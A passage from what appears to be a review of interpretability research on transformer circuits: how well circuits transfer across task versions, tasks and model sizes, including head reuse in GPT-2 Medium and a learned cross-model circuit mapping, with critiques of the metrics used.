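Every circuit scored highest on its own task, but scores on other versions and tasks ranged from worse than an empty circuit to more than half of the full model's performance. Circuits did not always transfer better to a new version of a task than to a different task. The circuit for repeated lists scored 0.55 on addition, while the circuit for the first of eight boxes scored 0.52 on the eighth.

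But the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and box questions was faithful to both, as if the search had merged two circuits, which Wang, Hu and colleagues did deliberately. Other mixtures gave similar results. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for repeated lists scored −0.47 on indirect-object sentences, but a circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Across ten pairs of tasks in three models, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on each of its tasks.

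The mixed circuits were no larger than the single-task ones. In the mixture of addition and boxes, only 43% of the circuit's edges also belonged to the addition circuit, but it scored just as high on addition as the addition circuit did. More than half of the addition circuit's edges could therefore be replaced without lowering the score, which helps to explain how circuits with low overlap can perform the same task.

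Not every mixture of tasks produces a combined circuit. With EAP in place of EAP-IG, the circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. We couldn't tell from a faithfulness score for the whole mixture whether the circuit worked for both tasks or mainly for one.

### A summarisation circuit as an average

Circuit searches combine mechanisms because they average each edge's score over all prompts before applying the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and an edge scores 0.8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.4, so it enters the circuit. If it scores 0.8 on only a tenth of the prompts, its average is 0.08 and it drops out, even though the model can't answer those prompts without it. In GPT-2 small, indirect-object sentences had to make up about 40% of a mixture of prompts before the circuit found on the mixture did as well on them as the circuit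 found on those sentences alone.

Summarisation is a much broader task than any of these. Copying a surname from the article, choosing which event to mention next and ending the summary are all next-token predictions, and a model may use different heads for each. It may also need different heads for sports reports and court reports. A single circuit for CNN/DailyMail could be an average over all these cases and leave out heads used only in rare ones. Change scores could also be averages of this kind, so Mishra's three layers might work together on every summary, or each might have changed for a different reason.

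Rai and colleagues propose a method that scores every edge on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores, and then finds a circuit for each group. On mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no task labels.

Grouping worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of versions whose circuits failed in both directions, it largely separated the two versions. But the groups' circuits clearly differed in which version they explained for only four pairs, compared with two for random groups of the same size. For the other pairs, grouping did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups did. These tests also relied on knowing how many versions there were, and nobody knows how many kinds of article or summary a news dataset contains.

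For summaries, sorting whole articles might not be enough, because a single summary can require the model to copy at one token and choose content at the next. The output tokens would then have to be sorted individually.

### Heads that two tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) offers the best-known evidence that a circuit can be useful beyond its own task. It compares the indirect-object task with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. A Colored Objects prompt starts with a solved example, so that the model replies with a colour. It then describes, for instance, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is.

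Path patching found 25 heads that were among the most important for both tasks. Another four were only in the indirect-object circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, so the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two heads, though that is a weak baseline. The percentage depends on the threshold for counting a head as important. Merullo and colleagues used the top 2% of heads in each stage of the search, the lowest threshold that included the known parts of both circuits.

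The roles of the heads are better evidence of whether a circuit transfers than the number of heads shared. Both tasks use largely the same duplicate-token, induction and mover heads, in the same roles, but they differ in the step just before the mover heads. At that step, the indirect-object task uses inhibition heads (the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small), which steer the mover heads away from a wrong answer. Colored Objects instead uses three "content gatherer" heads, which steer the mover heads towards the right colour by passing on which object the question is about.

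When Merullo and colleagues stopped the three content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy on Colored Objects fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%. The indirect-object circuit has 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit but none of the content gatherers, so it probably couldn't do Colored Objects on its own.

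### Repairing the second task

GPT-2 Medium always answered Colored Objects questions with one of the three colours in the list, but it was right only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues therefore made the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

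Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

The accuracy figures are easy to overrate, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. A negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers was almost certain to help. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, since they work mainly through other heads. After the intervention, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the inhibition heads' role in the indirect-object task would predict. The connection between inhibition heads and movers therefore still works on quite different prompts, even though the model doesn't use it properly.

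Both of these tasks end with copying one of a few words from the prompt, so the shared heads may have more to do with that last step than with either task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* acknowledges a similar problem in its own comparison. It found partial reuse when it tested heads selected on symbolic prompts on prompts in ordinary language, but both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the reuse might be limited to the answering step. A summariser also copies names from its input, so it may well use mover heads that other tasks use too, but finding them wouldn't show how it chooses what to include.

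### From a small model to a larger one

Merullo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Medium has the groups of heads known from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, with minor differences, but they had to search the larger model again. In an April 2026 preprint, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues try to avoid that search by predicting the larger model's circuit from the smaller one's.

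They score every attention head and MLP block in the small model for its importance to a task. In Llama-3 1B that gives a list of 528 numbers. A learned matrix converts the list into 700 scores, one for each head and MLP block in the 3B model, and a further function turns each score into a value m between 0 and 1. Each component's output then becomes

output = m × clean value + (1 − m) × corrupted value

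If m is 0.8, the clean value is 5 and the corrupted value is 1, the output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Training adjusts the matrix to keep the large model's predictions close to those on the clean prompt while keeping the average m low. Shao and colleagues then keep different shares of the highest-scoring components and measure faithfulness for each share. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share kept, and an untrained matrix usually scores 0.25.

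The mapping from Llama-3 1B to 3B averaged 0.44 over six tasks when trained without the task being tested, while searching the 3B model directly averaged 0.38. This comparison is weak evidence of how good the mapping is, because the direct search largely failed on three of the tasks, scoring 0.25 to 0.28 on indirect objects, addition and subtraction. In the 8B model, a mapping from the 1B model scored 0.46, while the direct search averaged 0.73.

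Shao and colleagues calculate recovery by dividing the mapping's score by the direct search's score. This ratio has the same weakness as a faithfulness score without a baseline, so the last column below gives the ratio after subtracting the untrained score from both. The results come from a test set of only 50 multiple-choice questions and use the mapping's best training arrangement.

| Models | Untrained | Mapping | Direct search | Reported recovery | Recovery above untrained |
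|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The control results show a similar pattern. When mapping from Llama-3 1B to 3B, shuffling the small model's scores before applying the matrix lowered the average from 0.44 to about 0.30, so the mapping uses information about which small-model components matter. When mapping from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B, shuffling the matrix's columns, which destroys the match between components, gave an average of 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the intact mapping.

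Shao and colleagues also trained the mapping matrix on one task at a time and tested it on all six. Many of the mappings worked well on other tasks, and some did better there than on the task used for training. The multiple-choice tasks often did well with mappings trained on other tasks. These results suggest that the correspondence between the two models is partly general. They are not evidence that the tasks share circuits, because the comparison varies only the task used to learn the correspondence.

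The learned mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium failed to locate the indirect-object circuit. It scored 0.22 to 0.25 on that task, no better than an untrained matrix, while the direct search scored 1.42. Merullo and colleagues had found the same groups of heads in both models by hand, so a mechanism can recur in a larger model even when a learned mapping between components can't locate it.

### What carries over to fine-tuned models

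Most of the circuits in these experiments come from single models, and none of the experiments compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. Two of the models Rai and colleagues studied had been instruction-tuned, but the study doesn't include their base models. We therefore don't know whether the components that change when a model learns one version of a task are the ones it uses for another.

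Still, a fine-tuned model is also a single model, and there is no obvious reason why its circuits should be less sensitive to the prompts. If moving a question from the first box to the eighth can make a circuit fail, then whichever method we use, we need a separate test to know whether a circuit found on news articles will hold for legal documents.

Mixed circuits could also distort a comparison between two models. Prakash and colleagues' prompts asked about different boxes in a list of seven, so their circuit for Llama-7B may combine mechanisms for different positions. If arithmetic training had improved only the mechanism for the last boxes, the average over all the prompts would look like a general improvement. Separate results for each position would show whether this had happened.

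Side effects of fine-tuning are more plausible when tasks share heads, because a change to a mover head could affect every task that relies on it. But we can't tell from the sharing alone whether the effect will be good or bad. Arithmetic training improved Llama's answers about boxes, while most of Li and colleagues' models got worse at one task after training on another. The share of edges the tasks had in common didn't reliably predict how much worse they got.

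A more direct test of transfer would be to take a model fine-tuned to summarize news, restore the base weights in the heads that changed most, and measure how much its performance drops on news, legal documents and meeting transcripts. The control would be to restore random heads from the same layers. If the drop were large on news but no greater than the control's on the other texts, the changes would be specific to news. Similar drops on all three would be the first evidence that changes from fine-tuning carry over to other versions of the task.
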